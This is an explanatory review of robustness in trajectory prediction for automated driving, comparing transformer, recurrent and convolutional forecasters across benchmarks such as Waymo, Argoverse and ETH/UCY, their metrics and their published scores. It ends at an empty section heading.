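# How robust transformer-based trajectory predictors are compared with recurrent and convolutional ones

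## The forecasting task, its benchmarks and the measures of robustness

Trajectory prediction, or motion forecasting, is the task of estimating where the cars, cyclists and pedestrians around a vehicle will be over the next few seconds. The planner, the software that chooses an automated vehicle's path, needs these predictions to leave room for what others are about to do. In the late 2010s most learned predictors were recurrent networks, which process a track one time step after another, or convolutional networks, which pass small learned filters over an image or a sequence. Since about 2021 transformers have largely replaced both. Their main operation is attention, a learned weighted average over the elements of a scene.

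The usual argument for switching to transformers is accuracy. Wilson, Qi and colleagues (2023) report in *Argoverse 2* that attention-based methods dominated the forecasting competitions they ran. Robustness, meaning how well a predictor holds up when its input is faulty, altered or unfamiliar, is a separate property, and it is hard to compare across model families because the models usually differ in more than one way. When Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022) compared three predictors in *Causal Agents*, the recurrent one had 125 million parameters and the two transformers had 15 and 42 million, and one of the transformers used a different coordinate system from the other two models.

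### What goes in and what comes out

An agent is any road user whose motion the system observes or predicts. The vehicle's perception software supplies a track for each agent: a list of states at regular intervals, each with a position and usually a heading, a speed and a type. Write $x_i^t$ for the state of agent $i$ at time $t$, with the present at $t=0$. In the formal version that Hagenus, Mathiesen and colleagues (2024) give in their survey *Robustness in trajectory prediction for autonomous vehicles*, a predictor $M_\theta$ with learned parameters $\theta$ maps the last $H$ states of all agents, $X$, to their next $T$ states. The observed stretch is the history and the stretch to predict is the horizon. Most current predictors also take in a map $m$ of lanes, crossings and road edges, and they return several possible futures for an agent instead of one:

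$$M_\theta(X, m) = \{(\hat y^1, p_1), \dots, (\hat y^K, p_K)\}$$

Each $\hat y^k$ is a path of $T$ future positions, and $p_k$ is its probability. These paths are called modes. A predictor needs several because a car nearing a junction may turn or go straight, and a single predicted path tends to fall between the two, where no driver would go. According to *MotionLM* (2023), the Waymo benchmark requires a predictor to output six paths per agent, with a likelihood for each.

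Those six paths describe one agent at a time, so the prediction is marginal. A joint prediction gives futures for several agents that are consistent with each other. If two cars approach a merge, a marginal predictor can give each of them a high probability of going first, while a joint predictor has to pair one car going first with the other waiting. In Waymo's interactive challenge, the six outputs are joint futures for a pair of agents.

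Most systems first move the scene into an agent-centric frame. They shift the coordinates so that the predicted agent sits at the origin, then rotate them by its current heading so that it always faces the same way. The network then does not have to learn a left turn separately for every compass direction, but every later step depends on one heading measurement.

The simplest predictor is the constant-velocity baseline, which involves no learning. It extends the current position $x^0$ in a straight line at the current velocity $v^0$, giving $\hat y_t = x^0 + t\,v^0$. It uses no map, no neighbours and, in this form, no history, so faults in those inputs cannot affect its predictions.

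### Three operations

A recurrent network keeps a vector $h_t$ as a running memory and updates it at each time step from the previous memory and the new state:

$$h_t = \tanh(W x_t + U h_{t-1} + b)$$

The matrices $W$ and $U$ and the vector $b$ are learned and stay the same at every step. Information from the first second of a track has to pass through every later update, so it tends to fade, and an error at one step carries into the next. Nearly all recurrent predictors use the LSTM (long short-term memory), a variant that adds a second memory vector and learned gates. The gates are numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much of the old memory to keep and how much of the new input to write. A typical plain example is the baseline in *Robustness Benchmark of Road User Trajectory Prediction Models for Automated Driving* (Muñoz Sánchez, Silvas and colleagues, 2023). Its first LSTM has three layers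 of 128 units and reads one second of an agent's positions, headings and velocities. A second LSTM then predicts the future positions one at a time, computing each from the one before.

Convolution replaces the running memory with a small window. A filter of width $k$ multiplies the $k$ most recent values by fixed learned weights and adds them up, and the same filter slides along the whole sequence:

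$$y_t = \phi\Big(\sum_{j=0}^{k-1} w_j\, x_{t-j} + b\Big)$$

Here $\phi$ is a simple nonlinear function. With weights $(1, -1)$, the sum is the distance covered since the last step, in effect a velocity; with $(1, -2, 1)$, it is the change in that distance, in effect an acceleration. Each filter covers only its own window, so the network stacks layers to cover a longer span. In two dimensions, the sum runs over a small square of pixels. MotionCNN, the convolutional model in the same benchmark, takes a top-down picture of 224 by 224 pixels with 25 channels: three for the road, eleven for the target's past and present positions and eleven for those of all other agents. On a lane graph, a network of connected lane segments, the sum runs over segments that join one another.

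Attention drops the window as well. The network multiplies each element of the scene (a time step, an agent, a piece of lane) by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The match between one element's query and another's key decides how much of the second element's value flows into the first. With all queries, keys and values stacked into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, this is scaled dot-product attention:

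$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

where $d$ is the length of the key vectors and the division keeps the scores from growing with it. The softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that sum to one. Any element can draw on any other in a single step, however far apart they are in time or space, and the formula contains no notion of order or distance unless the designer adds one to the inputs. The weights are also relative. Suppose three neighbouring cars get scores of 2, 1 and 0, which the softmax turns into weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Delete the third car, a parked one say, and the other two rise to 0.73 and 0.27 although nothing about them has changed.

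Predictors often mix these operations. The recurrent baselines that Waymo's researchers published encode tracks with an LSTM but add a graph network for the interactions between agents, and transformers commonly contain small networks between their attention layers that process each element separately. Each family is named after its main operation, which is one reason why a difference between two models seldom comes only from a difference between two operations.

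### The benchmarks

Most results on robustness come from five benchmarks. *Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), a survey, describes four of them: nuScenes, Argoverse 2, the Waymo Open Motion Dataset and the smaller INTERACTION dataset, which covers busy junctions and roundabouts. These four were recorded by cars with sensors on the roof. The fifth, ETH/UCY, is a set of pedestrian recordings from fixed overhead cameras. It is older and much smaller, but many papers on pedestrians still use it.

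| Benchmark | History | Horizon | Samples per second | Size | What counts towards the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETH/UCY | 3.2 s | 4.8 s | 2.5 | five pedestrian scenes | pedestrians; by custom, the best of 20 paths |
| nuScenes | 2 s | 6 s | 2 | about 41,000 scenarios, 5.5 hours | vehicles, one at a time |
| Argoverse 1 | 2 s | 3 s | 10 | 324,557 scenarios, 320 hours | one "focal" vehicle per scenario |
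| Argoverse 2 | 5 s | 6 s | 10 | 250,000 scenarios, 763 hours | one focal agent of five types; a wider set of agents for joint prediction |
| Waymo Open Motion | 1 s | 8 s | 10 | about 104,000 segments of 20 s, 574 hours | up to eight agents of three types; an interacting pair in the joint version |

Dataset sizes are hard to compare because each team cuts its recordings differently. *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019) released 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds, and the 41,000 scenarios are eight-second windows from them. *MotionLM* likewise counts 1.1 million nine-second training and test examples in the Waymo data.

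The benchmarks differ more in the length of the history they provide than in their forecasting horizon. An LSTM has to carry information across ten or eleven time steps on Waymo data and across fifty on Argoverse 2, so a model family that copes well with gaps in the history on one may not do so on the other. The tracks also differ in content. Argoverse 1 gives only the centre point of each object, so a predictor has to infer the heading from the motion, while Waymo and Argoverse 2 supply heading and velocity.

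All the larger driving datasets over-represent difficult moments by design. Chang, Lambert and colleagues (2019) observe in *Argoverse* that most cars in a given frame are parked or moving at nearly constant speed, so they searched 1,006 hours of driving for vehicles at intersections, in turns, in lane changes or in dense traffic, and kept 320 hours. Waymo favours agents that do not follow a constant velocity or a straight path. Argoverse 2 scores each track for rarity of object type, unusual motion, map complexity, neighbours and relation to the recording car, and keeps the highest-scoring tracks. The constant-velocity baseline gives a rough idea of the combined effect of selection and prediction horizon. Its average error is 3.53 m on Argoverse 1, 7.75 m on Argoverse 2 for vehicle-like agents and 11.0 m on Waymo's vehicles, so an error in metres is hard to interpret without knowing the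 dataset.

Two further choices bear directly on robustness, and the first is how clean the tracks are. *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the Waymo dataset, produced its tracks with an offboard system, software that runs after the drive with ample computing power and can use later sensor readings to correct earlier ones. The aim was to let researchers study behaviour and not sensor noise, and the measured position errors were close to those of human labellers. But a car on the road can't use later readings, so a predictor trained and tested on these tracks has never dealt with the input it would get in service.

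Benchmarks also differ in how they separate test data from training data. Argoverse 1 uses different parts of its two cities for training, validation and testing. Argoverse 2 divides its scenarios at random, and Waymo assigns them by recording date and vehicle, so the same junction can appear in both the training and test data. Scores on those two leaderboards are therefore in-distribution results, meaning that the test data come from the same source and conditions as the training data. They are poor evidence of how well a model would predict in a new city, which would be out-of-distribution.

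### Measures of accuracy

Nearly every study reports distances between the recorded future $y$ and the closest of the $K$ predicted paths. The minimum average displacement error (minADE) averages the distance over all time steps, and the minimum final displacement error (minFDE) takes it at the last step only:

$$\text{minADE}_K = \min_k \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert \hat y^k_t - y_t \rVert_2, \qquad \text{minFDE}_K = \min_k \lVert \hat y^k_T - y_T \rVert_2$$

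minADE has two versions. Waymo uses the lowest average error among the predicted paths. Argoverse, as described by Chang and colleagues, uses the average error of the path with the best endpoint, which can be higher. If one path has an average error of 1.0 m and an endpoint error of 3.0 m, and another has 1.4 m and 2.0 m, Waymo's minADE is 1.0 m and Argoverse's is 1.4 m. Studies also use different prediction horizons. Roelofs and colleagues take the mean of minADE at three, five and eight seconds, whereas the main results of Ettinger and colleagues are for eight seconds alone, which yields larger numbers.

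The number of guesses matters more than either of these. Adding a path to a set can lower minADE but never raise it, because the formula does not penalise bad guesses. One baseline from Chang and colleagues looks up the most similar tracks in the training data and copies their continuations. With a single guess, its endpoint error on Argoverse 1 was 7.88 m, compared with 4.97 m for an LSTM. With six guesses its error fell to 3.29 m, while the LSTM, which could produce only one path, remained at 4.97 m. Comparisons between a single-path recurrent baseline and a six-path transformer are common in this literature, and some of the gap comes from the difference in the number of guesses.

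Miss rate is the share of cases in which none of the $K$ paths ends close enough to the agent's true position. On Argoverse, the limit is 2 m. For Waymo, Ettinger and colleagues set separate limits across and along the agent's direction of travel, reasoning that being in the wrong lane is a different mistake from being a little slow. The limits are 1 m sideways and 2 m lengthwise at three seconds, and 3 m and 6 m at eight seconds. They shrink by up to half for slow agents. Miss rate doesn't measure the size of a miss, so on Argoverse it stays the same when a robustness test raises errors from 3 m to 30 m.

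Unlike these measures, mean average precision (mAP), the main measure on Waymo's joint challenge, uses the predicted probabilities. It ranks predictions by confidence, counts only one match per agent as correct and averages over eight shapes of path, so rare U-turns weigh as much as straight driving. Waymo's marginal challenge uses a softer variant. Argoverse 2 ranks entries by brier-minFDE, which adds $(1-p)^2$ to the endpoint error, where $p$ is the probability given to the best path. In experiments by Ettinger and colleagues, minADE kept improving as the number of guesses grew, but mAP peaked at three guesses for the shorter horizons and at six for the eight-second horizon.

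Off-road rate and collision rate measure whether predictions make sense in the scene. Off-road rate is the share of predicted paths that leave the drivable area at some point. Chang and colleagues report its complement, drivable area compliance, which is $(n-m)/n$ if $m$ of $n$ paths leave the drivable area. Collision rate is the share of cases in which a predicted path runs into another agent. Waymo's version, the overlap rate, uses the most confident joint prediction and tests whether the agents' bounding boxes intersect any other visible object at any time step. Off-road rate is especially useful in robustness work because it needs no recorded future. If a researcher bends the road in the map, the driver's recorded path is no longer the right answer, but a predicted path that leaves the drivable area is still wrong.

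Roelofs and colleagues had a related worry, that the recorded future is only one of several sensible ways to drive. They therefore also compare a model's output before and after a change to the scene, without using the recorded future. They draw both sets of six predicted paths on a grid of half-metre cells and divide the number of cells that both sets cover by the number that at least one covers. A result of 1 means the two sets cover the same cells, and 0 means they do not overlap. The measure ignores speed and probability, so a predictor that keeps the same six paths but moves all its probability from "turn" to "straight" would still score 1.

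### Four meanings of robustness

Papers use "robustness" to mean at least four different things, which require different tests and different behaviour from the predictor.

The simplest kind of robustness is tolerance of faulty input. Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues tested three faults that they had met when running predictors in a real vehicle: the road information is missing, the perception system detects an agent so late that there is only one observation of it, or the measured heading is badly wrong, which they simulate with an error of 90 degrees. These faults don't change what happens on the road, so the recorded future is still the correct answer. But the predictor has less information, so it can't be expected to do as well. It is reasonable to expect that its error grows only moderately and that it uses the information that is left.

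Other tests change the scene in ways that should not affect the prediction. Roelofs and colleagues asked five people to watch each scene and mark every agent that could influence the recording car. They treated an agent as causal if at least one person had marked it, then deleted all the other agents. If the labels are right, the deletion does not change the car's true path, and an ideal predictor's output would stay the same. This standard is stricter than the one for faults, because any change in the prediction counts against the model, even one that brings it closer to the true path.

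Deliberate manipulation involves searching for the small change that does the most damage, for instance a slight weave in a car's past track that makes the predictor forecast a lane change. Hagenus and colleagues stress that such a test needs an attack model, a precise statement of what the attacker may alter and by how much. They also warn that a large enough change to a car's history changes what the history means, so a different forecast may be correct. Results also depend on how thoroughly the attacker searched, so a model can look robust because the attack was weak.

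The fourth sense of robustness is performance in unfamiliar places or on unfamiliar behaviour, such as another city, another country's driving habits, or a road layout or speed that is rare in the training data. Researchers test this on different scenes rather than altered versions of the same ones, so they cannot compare errors scene by scene. If error rises in a new city, the cause may be partly that the city is harder to predict, not only that it is unfamiliar. Some studies try to separate the two effects by scoring each model relative to a reference model on the same data.

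Robustness in one sense is little assurance of robustness in another. Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues found that training on a fault generally reduced the damage from that fault, but they argue that it does not guarantee protection against unforeseen faults. A predictor can also be unaffected by a fault in an input because it never used that input.

### How the measure can decide the winner

Suppose model A has an average error of 1.0 m on ordinary data and 1.5 m after some fault, and model B goes from 2.0 m to 2.4 m. Relative degradation is the rise as a percentage of the ordinary error:

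$$\%\Delta = 100 \times \frac{\text{error}_{\text{altered}} - \text{error}_{\text{ordinary}}}{\text{error}_{\text{ordinary}}}$$

If a fault raises predictor A's error by 50%, from 1.0 m to 1.5 m, and B's by 20%, from 2.0 m to 2.4 m, B looks far more robust. But A is still 0.9 m more accurate with the fault present, and its error would have to rise by 140% to equal B's. The same increase in metres is a larger percentage for an accurate model because its ordinary error is smaller, so percentages favour models that were poor to begin with. When Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues removed the road map, the error of MultiPath++, a strong predictor with recurrent encoders, rose by 72%, from 1.34 m to 2.30 m. The error of the plain LSTM, which takes no map, stayed at 5.16 m.

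Absolute error under the fault matters most for a planner, because the car will act on that forecast. Relative degradation indicates how much a model's accuracy depended on the missing input. Transformers can show greater relative degradation than other models without having a larger error in metres.

Averages have a second weakness. Take a model that is 2.0 m off in each of two scenes. After a change that should not matter, it is 3.0 m off in one and 1.0 m off in the other. The average is still 2.0 m and the relative degradation is zero, although both predictions moved a good deal. Per-example sensitivity catches this by taking the size of the change in each scene before averaging:

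$$\text{Abs}(\Delta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left| \text{error}^{\text{altered}}_i - \text{error}^{\text{ordinary}}_i \right|$$

In the example it is 1.0 m. Roelofs and colleagues introduced it because increases and decreases in error cancel out on a large scale in real data. When they deleted the irrelevant agents, MultiPath++ became more accurate in 43.0% of scenes. Its average error rose by only 5%, from 0.376 m to 0.395 m, but the error in a typical scene rose or fell by 0.141 m, more than a third of the original average.

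Per-example sensitivity suits changes that should make no difference. It is less suited to faults, where predictions are bound to move somewhat. It also treats gains and losses alike, so it does not show whether a model has become dangerous or merely different. Per-example sensitivity shares the problem with percentages too. Among the six model versions that Roelofs and colleagues tested, a MultiPath++ trained to predict every agent in the scene, rather than only the recording car, had the largest change in metres, 0.226 m. It also had the largest ordinary error, and dividing the change by that error gave it the smallest sensitivity of the six, 25.1%. Whether this recurrent model appears more or less robust than the transformers therefore depends on whether the change is measured in metres or as a percentage.

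## The three families of predictor and their accuracy

The eleven models described here predict future paths from tracks in different ways, and their names don't reliably indicate how they work. For example, MultiPath and MultiPath++ both came from Waymo, but MultiPath is a convolutional network that processes an image, while MultiPath++ encodes tracks with LSTMs.

### Eleven models from input to output

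Social LSTM (2016) predicts pedestrians' paths without using a map. It runs a copy of the same LSTM for each person. Before each update, a pooling layer lays a grid around the person and adds up the memory vectors of the neighbours in each cell. The LSTM receives these sums along with the person's own position. It outputs a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution over the next position. To predict further ahead, the network treats a position from that distribution as a new observation and repeats the step until the end of the horizon.

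Trajectron++ (2020) covers vehicles as well as pedestrians. One LSTM encodes the agent's own history, further LSTMs encode the combined motion of its neighbours, and a small convolutional network processes an image of the surrounding map. The model then samples a hidden variable, which roughly corresponds to a choice of manoeuvre, and a recurrent decoder turns it into a trajectory. Each new sample gives another possible trajectory. For cars, the decoder outputs accelerations and turning rates, which a simple equation of motion converts into positions so that a predicted car can't slide sideways.

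MultiPath (2019), a convolutional model, represents the road and the agents' past positions as channels of one top-down image. Its network computes features for the whole scene once, then crops and rotates a patch of them for each agent. The model starts from a fixed set of typical paths, called anchors, found by clustering the training data. For each anchor, the network outputs a probability, a correction to the path and a Gaussian uncertainty around each point.

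MotionCNN (2021) is a simpler model that draws a separate image for each agent and passes it through a standard image-recognition network pretrained on ordinary photographs. The last layer outputs the coordinates of several paths and a confidence for each. The model has no separate module for interaction, so other road users affect the forecast only through the pixels that represent them in the image.

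LaneGCN (2020) uses convolution without images. One-dimensional filters slide along each agent's track, and a graph convolution passes information between each lane segment and the segments before, after and beside it. The model then passes information from agents to lanes, among lanes, from lanes back to agents, and among agents. Three of these four exchanges use attention, although researchers usually class LaneGCN as a convolutional model. It outputs six paths and their probabilities.

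MultiPath++ (2021) is the main hybrid. It replaces MultiPath's image with polylines, chains of short line segments that trace lanes and road edges. LSTMs encode the tracks and small feed-forward networks encode the polylines. Multi-context gating then combines them by multiplying the features of each element by a summary of the rest of the scene and keeping the largest values. This serves much the same purpose as attention with less computation. The anchors, which were fixed paths in MultiPath, are vectors that the network learns along with its other weights.

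AgentFormer (2021), a transformer, puts the states of all agents at all past time steps into one sequence and applies attention across it. Plain attention doesn't distinguish an agent's own past from another agent's, so AgentFormer uses different learned weights for the two cases. It then samples hidden variables for all the agents and predicts their futures jointly, one time step at a time.

Scene Transformer (2021), from Google and Waymo, represents the scene as a grid with a row for each agent and a column for each time step, including the empty future steps. Its layers alternate between attention across time, across agents and to the road, and the network predicts all future steps in one pass. All agents share one coordinate frame. The same network can be trained for marginal or joint prediction, depending on whether the training loss uses the best future for each agent or for the whole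 scene.

Wayformer (2022), also from Waymo, returns to the agent-centric frame. In its early-fusion version, a single attention encoder processes tracks, neighbours, traffic lights and road elements together as one set. Mode queries, which are trained vectors, then collect information from the encoded scene, and each query produces one possible future.

Motion Transformer (MTR, 2022) restricts attention in its encoder to nearby elements. Its decoder starts from 64 queries, each attached to a typical endpoint. Each decoder layer revises each query's path and gathers map information from around the revised path. This produces 64 candidate paths, and a filter called non-maximum suppression deletes those that end close to a more confident one until six remain.

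QCNet (2023) describes each lane and agent state in that element's own coordinates instead of a central frame, and gives the attention layers the relative distances, directions and time gaps between elements. Its decoder proposes each path in several stages, each continuing from the one before, and a second module refines the proposals. This transformer therefore contains some recurrence, just as LaneGCN contains some attention.

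| Model | Year | Track encoder | Map format | Coordinate frame | Output | Parameters (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social LSTM | 2016 | LSTM | none | shared ground plane | one Gaussian per step | – |
| Trajectron++ | 2020 | LSTM | image | centred on each agent | sampled futures, marginal | – |
| MultiPath | 2019 | 2D convolution | image | shared image, cropped per agent | fixed anchors, marginal | – |
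| MotionCNN | 2021 | 2D convolution | image | agent-centric | several paths, marginal | – |
| LaneGCN | 2020 | 1D convolution | lane graph | agent-centric | six paths, marginal | – |
| MultiPath++ | 2021 | LSTM | polylines | agent-centric | learned anchors, marginal | 125 |
| AgentFormer | 2021 | attention | image, optional | shared | sampled futures, joint | – |
| Scene Transformer | 2021 | attention | polylines | shared | six futures, marginal or joint | 15 or 7.6 |
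| Wayformer | 2022 | attention | polylines | agent-centric | learned queries, marginal | 42 or 15.1 |
| MTR | 2022 | attention | polylines | agent-centric | 64 candidates cut to six, marginal | 60 or 27.2 |
| QCNet | 2023 | attention | polylines | one per element | learned queries, marginal | 7.6 |

The parameter counts come from robustness studies that retrained the models. Roelofs and colleagues used MultiPath++ and the larger versions of Scene Transformer and Wayformer. Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS*, trained the smaller versions, so "Wayformer" can mean two networks, one almost three times the size of the other. They also cut MTR from 60 to 27.2 million parameters because they lacked the computing power for the full model. QCNet's size comes from Yao, Goehring and Reichardt (2025), in *Beyond In-Distribution Performance*. A dash marks models that these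 studies did not include. The transformer in a comparison is not always the bigger network, since MultiPath++ is larger than all the transformers here.

### The early comparison on pedestrians

Giuliari, Hasan and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Networks for Trajectory Forecasting*, were the first to try a transformer on this task. They used the original machine translation design and gave it one person's past positions, without neighbours or a map. Their main test was TrajNet, a benchmark with 3,161 test tracks in which each method uses 3.2 seconds of history to make a single prediction of the next 4.8 seconds. TrajNet ranks methods by the mean of the average and final displacement errors. The transformer scored 0.776 m, the best published result at the time, and a plain LSTM scored 1.140 m.

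But the plain LSTM was a weak comparison. It was a ready-made implementation from the MATLAB documentation, and it came 34th, behind a simple linear baseline that scored 0.894 m. The runner-up to the transformer, RED, was also recurrent. It encodes the track and then predicts the whole future path at once, and its best version scored 0.781 m, half a centimetre behind the transformer. A convolutional network for sequences scored 0.841 m. BERT, a transformer about 2.2 times the size of the winning one, came 25th with 0.897 m, which Giuliari and colleagues attributed to a shortage of training data.

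The two models also predicted much further ahead than in training. At 4.8 seconds the average error was 0.71 m for the transformer and 0.78 m for the LSTM. At 12.8 seconds it was 2.98 m and 4.13 m. The transformer's advantage grew with the horizon, but the LSTM was again the MATLAB one, so we can't tell from this experiment how much accuracy a better recurrent model would have lost.

On the older ETH/UCY recordings, the transformer had an average error of 0.54 m and a final error of 1.17 m, compared with 0.70 m and 1.52 m for an LSTM. Here Giuliari and colleagues had copied the LSTM's scores from an earlier paper. Two years later an overlapping team trained both networks itself. Franco, Placidi and colleagues (2022), in *Under the Hood of Transformer Networks for Trajectory Forecasting*, kept the data and the input the same and varied the form of the output. In one version the network predicted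 a position change directly (regression), in another a Gaussian distribution over changes, and in a third it chose among 1,000 typical changes, as a classifier would. The averages over the five scenes, in metres, were:

| Output format | LSTM, average / final error | Transformer, average / final error |
|---|---|---|
| Regression | 0.55 / 1.15 | 0.53 / 1.14 |
| Gaussian | 0.73 / 1.51 | 0.81 / 1.48 |
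| Choice among 1,000 movements | 1.57 / 2.87 | 0.53 / 1.13 |

With regression, the transformer's lead shrinks from 16 cm to 2 cm, and the LSTM is slightly ahead in two of the five scenes. With a Gaussian output, the LSTM has the lower average error. The transformer wins clearly only when the output is a choice among 1,000 movements, which is also the output with which the LSTM does worst. Franco and colleagues conclude that transformers beat LSTMs by a large margin, about 25%, but that figure again uses the LSTM scores from the literature. The results from their own retrained models suggest a narrower conclusion, that the two networks are about equally good at extending one pedestrian's path and the transformer does far better with a large discrete output. This matters for predicting several futures, because a choice among movements can give high probability to both left and right.

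Franco and colleagues also compared more complete models on the same data, scoring each by the best of 20 guesses. Trajectron++ had an average error of 0.21 m and a final error of 0.45 m, while AgentFormer had errors of 0.18 m and 0.29 m. Y-Net, a convolutional model that processes images of the scene and first estimates where the person is heading, did best, with 0.18 m and 0.27 m. As late as 2022, then, attention-based models had no clear lead on this benchmark.

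Scores that papers copy from each other may not be comparable, even when the dataset and metric appear to match. For Trajectron++ with a single guess, Giuliari and colleagues list errors of 0.34 m and 0.84 m, while Franco and colleagues list 0.19 m and 0.41 m. Franco and colleagues also list higher errors, 0.21 m and 0.45 m, for the same model with 20 guesses. Extra guesses cannot raise the error, so at least one of these figures probably comes from a different protocol.

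### Published scores on driving data

The scores below are for marginal prediction on the Waymo data with six guesses. They come from two pages on Wizwand, a website that collects results from papers: *Motion Forecasting on Waymo Open Motion Dataset 2021* and *Marginal Motion Prediction on Waymo Open Motion Dataset (WOMD) v1.1 (val)*. The second page seems to mix validation and test results, so differences in the second decimal place mean little. An ensemble merges the predictions of separately trained networks.

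| Model | Track encoder | Single or ensemble | minADE (m) | minFDE (m) | Miss rate | mAP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPath | convolution | not stated | 0.88 | 2.04 | 34.5% | – |
| Scene Transformer | attention | not stated | 0.612 | 1.212 | 15.6% | 27.9 |
| MTR | attention | single | 0.605 | 1.225 | 13.7% | 41.6 |
| MTR | attention | ensemble | 0.569 | 1.153 | 12.4% | 43.2 |
| MultiPath++ | LSTM | ensemble | 0.556 | 1.158 | 13.4% | 40.9 |
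| Wayformer | attention | not stated | 0.545 | 1.126 | 12.3% | 41.2 |
| MTR, six direct outputs | attention | single | 0.516 | 1.040 | 12.3% | 32.5 |

Wizwand also lists an mAP of 40.9 for MultiPath, the same value as for MultiPath++. That mAP is hard to believe for a model with a miss rate of 34.5%.

The biggest improvement in the table came between two non-transformer models, MultiPath and MultiPath++, where minADE fell by 37%, from 0.88 m to 0.556 m. In MultiPath++, Waymo replaced the image with polylines, the fixed anchors with learned ones, and convolution with LSTMs and gating, and merged several networks. Wayformer then replaced the LSTMs and gating with attention, which lowered minADE by a further 2%. The comparison is rough because these are whole systems, not controlled experiments. Still, if attention over the track were the main source of accuracy, Wayformer should have improved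 on MultiPath++ by much more.

Ensembling alone lowers MTR's error from 0.605 m to 0.569 m, a change more than three times the gap between MultiPath++ and Wayformer. Roelofs and colleagues point out that the leaderboard result of MultiPath++ also comes from an ensemble, so they retrained single models for their own tests. Comparing a single MTR model with the MultiPath++ ensemble would unfairly make the older model look clearly better.

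The third version of MTR in the table outputs six paths directly instead of filtering 64 candidates. Its minADE of 0.516 m is the best in the table, but its mAP drops by nine points. *Towards Metric-Agnostic Trajectory Forecasting* (Knoche, de Geus and Leibe, 2026) explains why. Placing several guesses close together around the most likely endpoint lowers displacement errors, whereas mAP credits only one path inside a window around the true endpoint and so favours guesses that are spread out. Teams adapt the training loss and candidate filtering to their target benchmark. A transformer tuned for Waymo can therefore have worse displacement errors than an LSTM-based model without being a worse predictor overall.

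In the joint task, the type of output again matters more than the type of encoder. Wizwand's *Multi-Agent Motion Prediction on Waymo Open Motion Dataset (WOMD) Interactive (val)* lists scene-level minADE, the average error across agents in the best joint prediction. MultiPath++ scores 1.00 m and Wayformer 0.99 m. MultiPath++ has the higher mAP (18 against 16), while Wayformer has the lower miss rate (47% against 54%). Training Scene Transformer with a joint loss instead of a marginal one reduces its minADE from 1.12 m to 0.97 m and its rate of overlaps between predicted agents from 9.1% to 4.6%.

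Differences within the transformer family can be larger still. Navarro and colleagues trained four transformers from scratch on the same subset of about 45,000 Waymo scenarios. On a random test split, Wayformer had a minFDE of 2.33 m, AutoBot (1.5 million parameters) 2.50 m, MTR 3.32 m and Scene Transformer 4.33 m. Scene Transformer's error was 86% higher than Wayformer's, compared with 8% in the published scores above. The absolute errors in the two sets of scores are not comparable, because the amount of training data and perhaps the horizons differ. The change in the ratio is a better guide, and it suggests that the training set-up affects the ranking at least as much as the design does. AutoBot was also more accurate than an MTR eighteen times its size.

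Yao and colleagues compared three models on Argoverse 2 and Waymo, using 5 seconds of history and a 4.1-second horizon on both datasets. The models were QCNet, Forecast-MAE, which is a smaller transformer with 1.9 million parameters, and their own model of 0.345 million parameters, which represents tracks, lanes and predictions as polynomials. QCNet had the lowest minFDE with six guesses on both datasets, 0.701 m on Argoverse 2 and 0.696 m on Waymo. The better of two versions of the polynomial model was 23% worse on Argoverse 2 and 15% worse on Waymo, with QCNet having 22 times as many parameters. QCNet ran out of memory when training on Waymo's more detailed maps, so the team limited it to the nearest 50 agents and 80 map elements. Its lead on Waymo might otherwise have been larger.

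### The leaderboards in 2026

According to Waymo's *Challenges*, the company is not running formal competitions in 2026, but its leaderboards remain open to new entries. Under the current rules in Waymo's *Motion Prediction*, entries compete on soft mAP, averaged over 3, 5 and 8 seconds and over agent types. Unlike ordinary mAP, soft mAP does not penalise extra paths inside the window. The current board accepts only results from 18 March 2024 onwards. Waymo changed how it sorts paths into shapes that day, which shifted mAP slightly, so mAP figures from older papers are not strictly comparable with current ones.

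The recent winners whose designs are public still use attention. QCNet won Argoverse's 2023 multi-agent forecasting competition, according to Argoverse's *Prior Competitions*. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) report in *Mode-as-Sequence* that their ModeSeq models won two Waymo competitions, the 2024 motion prediction track for entries without laser-scanner data and the 2025 interaction challenge. In July 2026, Knoche and colleagues claimed that their model DONUT-NLL had the best results on every metric of Waymo's motion prediction benchmark. They also describe the results of the original DONUT, from 2025, on Argoverse 2 as state-of-the-art.

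DONUT reached the top of Waymo's benchmark after Knoche and colleagues changed its training loss and the way its final paths were chosen, but kept its architecture. The original loss rewarded small endpoint errors, and the model's soft mAP on Waymo was extremely poor. The new loss trained the model to give the true path a high probability. A separate procedure then used the predicted probabilities to pick the six paths expected to score best on each metric. Both the distance errors and the mAP improved. The same procedure also raised MTR's scores on every metric without retraining. A reader who saw only DONUT's first Waymo result could have blamed the network for a weakness that came from its training loss.

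Some models now generate a future piece by piece. DONUT uses attention layers throughout but extends the path in successive chunks, as a recurrent decoder does. Others, such as MotionLM, divide motion into a fixed vocabulary of short movements, called tokens, and predict each one from those before it, much as a language model predicts the next word. These autoregressive models, which build each prediction on their own earlier output, compete with the one-pass transformers, and work on them continues, as in *MoCAR* (October 2026). They are transformers too, so they have not displaced attention, but they return to the step-by-step output of Social LSTM. Zhou and colleagues identify the accumulation of errors over long horizons as a weakness of the old recurrent decoders, and any model that predicts from its own output can in principle have the same problem.

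These generators can produce any number of sampled futures, but the benchmark accepts only six. Knoche and colleagues note that the usual solution is to cluster the samples and submit the cluster centres, which favours small displacement errors over broad coverage. A generator's mAP therefore depends partly on this clustering.

State-space models are the main recurrent alternative. They keep a running memory like an LSTM, but the update is linear in that memory, so long sequences can be processed in parallel during training. Mamba, the best-known version, also lets the current input control how much of the memory to keep. The site Wizwand ranks Tamba, a forecaster with Mamba layers, first on the Argoverse 1 test set, with a brier-minFDE of 1.67. Wayformer leads a separate list, apparently for the same benchmark, with 1.74. DeMo, another forecaster with Mamba layers, also heads one of the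 site's lists. These second-hand figures suggest that state-space layers are competitive on Argoverse data. But Tamba and DeMo both combine them with attention, so their results do not show that a purely recurrent model would be as accurate.

### What changed together with attention

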